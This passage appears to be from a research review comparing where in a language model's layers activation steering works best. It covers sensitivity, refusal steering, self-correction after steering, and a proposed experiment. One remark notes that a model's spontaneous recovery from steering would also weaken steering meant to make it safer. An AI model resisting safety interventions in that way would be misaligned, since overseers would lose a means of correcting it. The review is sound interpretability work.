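Each push is 1% of the activation's length. On arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B, λ fell steadily from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped to 1,469 at layer 25, the last layer. Steering tended to work better where λ was low, with a rank correlation of −0.71 across five kinds of task. Billa treats a high λ as a sign of an unstable layer, where steering has unpredictable effects.

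The growth of activations with depth may be a simpler explanation for part of this pattern, because the formula divides by the absolute length of the push, not by its relative strength. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports typical activation lengths for two layers of instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. Multiplying λ by these lengths gives the reaction to a push of fixed relative strength.

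| | Layer 22 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 699 | 415 |
| Length of the residual stream | about 75 | about 188 |
| λ × length | about 52,000 | about 78,000 |

Layer 24 is 41% less sensitive than layer 22 by absolute length, but about 49% more sensitive by relative strength. The calculation is only approximate because Billa used the base model, but it suggests that λ falls between these layers because the residual stream is longer, not because it is more stable. The jump at layer 25 needs a separate check because Khan and colleagues give no length for that layer. The model may also respond differently to real steering vectors than to random ones.

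### Steering close to the output

Khan and colleagues compared interventions with the same target effect. They steered along features from sparse autoencoders and tested eight positive coefficients from 0.25 to 20, looking for the smallest that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. Depth here is the layer number divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Layer | Depth | Features that never reached 10 points | Average coefficient for the rest |
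|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 77% | 12 of 100 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 85% | 27 of 100 | 3.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 92% | text broke down | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 48% | 2 of 75 | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 86% | 46 of 100 | 4.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 47% | 0 of 300 | 6.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 72% | 0 of 300 | 6.71 |

In all three models, the required coefficient rose with depth, and in both Gemma models more features failed at the later layers. A failure can mean that the model ignored the feature or that it produced garbled text, because the researchers detected refusals by looking for set phrases, which garbled text rarely contains. The features also differ from layer to layer, so the table doesn't track a single direction across layers. The experiment didn't measure side effects, so it doesn't show whether late steering did more harm than early steering at the same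 target effect.

At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, so many answers degenerated that the researchers excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute this to a stronger push, saying that the push scales with the length of the residual stream and so was about 2.5 times as large at layer 24 as at layer 22 for the same coefficients. However, a push that scales with the residual stream has the same relative strength at both layers. The formula in the paper doesn't include this scaling, and without it the push would have been weaker relative to the stream at layer 24. Either way, a higher relative strength can't explain the degenerate answers. Layer 24 may be more fragile, as the rescaled λ also suggests, or its features may be harder to use for refusal.

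Billa got some of the strongest results at this layer of the base model, but those results were for one-word answers. So whether a late layer is safe depends on what the operator wants to change.

### Recovery after steering

Steering at an early layer leaves more layers after it, and these might correct the change. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of correction that is visible in the output, by asking models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them towards something unrelated. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability and steered towards body positions, it began with standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant answer.

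This model restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, although their features came from an autoencoder trained on layer 50. They report that layer 33 gave better results and clearer recoveries, and suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to process and correct the intervention. They didn't test this explanation, and they give no figures for layer 50. In Gemma-2-27B, they tried layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because recovery was more common there. They acknowledge that choosing a layer for its favourable results could introduce bias.

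Differences in steering strength could produce the same pattern. Recovery was most common at a strength slightly below the one that gave first attempts an average score of 30 out of 100. Weaker steering left little to correct, while stronger steering produced text too broken to recover. If the strength at one layer was closer to this level, steering there would produce more recoveries regardless of how many layers followed. McKenzie and colleagues calibrated the strength for each feature in their main experiments, and calibrating it the same way at each of the two layers would remove this problem.

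The number of layers after the intervention may still affect whether the model stays on topic, but it isn't the only thing that changes with depth. In another experiment, the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart. When a steered model writes off-topic text, that text passes back through the whole network, including the layers before the intervention, and steering later leaves more of those layers untouched.

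Recovery limits the damage from an unwanted push, but it would equally weaken a push meant to make the model safer.

### Leaving out the first and last layers

*Steering by Influence* reports ability scores for a coarser comparison, between steering every layer and steering every layer except the first and last. In both cases, steering rescales and shifts each dimension of the activations. The AcT method fits each layer separately, while LinEAS trains them all together. Versions marked IF also use the paper's scores to weight the training examples.

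In the table, each cell gives the result with all layers steered, followed by the result without the first and last.

| Model and aim | Method | Target measure | MMLU accuracy | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, less toxic text | LinEAS | 9.5% → 7.1% toxic | 52.0% → 54.1% | 32.4 → 31.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, mention an object | IF-AcT | 72.1% → 70.0% mention it | 26.7% → 36.4% | 1,010 → 162 |
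| Llama-3.2-3B, less toxic text | IF-AcT | 17.7% → 22.0% toxic | 27.6% → 52.4% | 34.7 → 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mention an object | LinEAS | 28.7% → 7.5% mention it | 49.7% → 55.6% | 44.9 → 25.3 |

Without steering, MMLU accuracy was about 55% in Gemma and 56% in Llama, and perplexity was 32.3 and 24.2.

The two Gemma rows come closest to an equal target effect. When the aim was to mention an object, leaving out two layers reduced the target effect by only 2 points, but recovered almost 10 points of MMLU accuracy and cut perplexity to about a sixth. This is good evidence that steering the first or last layer can do a lot of harm with little benefit. The toxicity result is less clear, because the gain in accuracy is small, and on another set of prompts leaving out the two layers raised toxicity from 8.3% to 9.8%.

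In Llama's object results, leaving out two layers removed nearly all of the damage, but it also removed most of the steering effect, measured against the 3.5% of the time that the unsteered model already mentioned the object. Much of the improvement in ability may come from steering less, so the comparison has to include the target effect.

The researchers suggest that leaving the first layer alone helps the model understand the text, and that leaving the last alone makes its choice of words less volatile. They excluded both layers from the intervention together, so the results can't show which one causes the harm. They also leave comparisons at matched perplexity or ability to future work.

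### Are middle layers the safest?

Some evidence suggests that steering middle layers does less harm to fluency and exam performance than steering the very first or last ones. *Steering by Influence* shows the benefit of avoiding both ends of the network, and Khan and colleagues found that their refusal features became harder to use in late layers. But neither result compares a middle layer with its neighbours.

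For other behaviours, the evidence is against the middle layers at equal relative strength, because the largest changes in Raj's experiment occurred at layer 13. The middle may still be safest at equal target effect. In that experiment, losses on Wikipedia text and maths grew with relative strength, so a layer where steering works well can be safer because it needs less strength. This would favour whichever layers steer a given behaviour best, which are about two thirds of the way through for CAA in Qwen2.5 and near the end for one-word facts.

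A reasonable starting rule is therefore to avoid the first and last layers, find the layers where a small relative strength is enough, and measure side effects at several of those layers. There is much less support for choosing the exact middle of the network.

### An experiment that separates place from dose

Khan and colleagues matched the target effect but measured no side effects, while the other comparisons measured side effects or recovery without matching the target effect by design. An experiment that does both could work as follows:

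1. **Choose layers across the whole network.** Build a vector at each of seven depths from the same examples, including one near each end.
2. **Use the same relative strengths everywhere.** Steer in both directions at, for example, 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the residual stream's length.
3. **Mark where the text breaks down.** Ong and colleagues reject a range of strengths if it raises the perplexity of the answers, as judged by the unsteered model, by more than 20%, or if too much of the text is repetition.
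4. **Measure the target and the side effects at every setting.** The target needs free-form answers as well as two-choice questions, and the side effects should go beyond ability tests.
5. **Add random vectors of the same length at every layer.** They show how much damage any push of that size would do there.
6. **Match the target effect.** For each layer, find the strength that produces a chosen change in behaviour, then compare the side effects at those strengths on new questions.

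For the last step, the experimenter can adapt McKenzie and colleagues' search, which raises or lowers the steering strength until the average score reaches a fixed value. At some layers, the text may break down before the steering reaches the chosen effect. The experimenter should report those layers as failures, because leaving them out would make the remaining layers look typical.

The random vectors help explain any difference that remains. If they do more damage at one layer than at another when applied at the same relative strength, that layer itself is more sensitive. If only the behaviour vectors do more damage there, the likely cause is what those vectors contain at that depth, such as a larger share of some other behaviour.

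The steering vector also differs between layers, which is a separate confound. An experimenter can test for this by adding one layer's vector at another layer, rescaled to the same relative strength. If layer 13's vector does as little harm at layer 20 as it does at layer 13, while layer 20's own vector does more, the extra harm comes from the vector rather than from the layer where it is added.

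The experiment would take a manageable amount of computation. Seven layers, five strengths and two directions make 70 settings. Running each setting on the 4,418 questions that Raj used to choose coefficients would produce about 309,000 short answers per behaviour and model, not counting the random controls. For comparison, Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 full answers per model, all at a single layer, and scored each on 67 behaviours.
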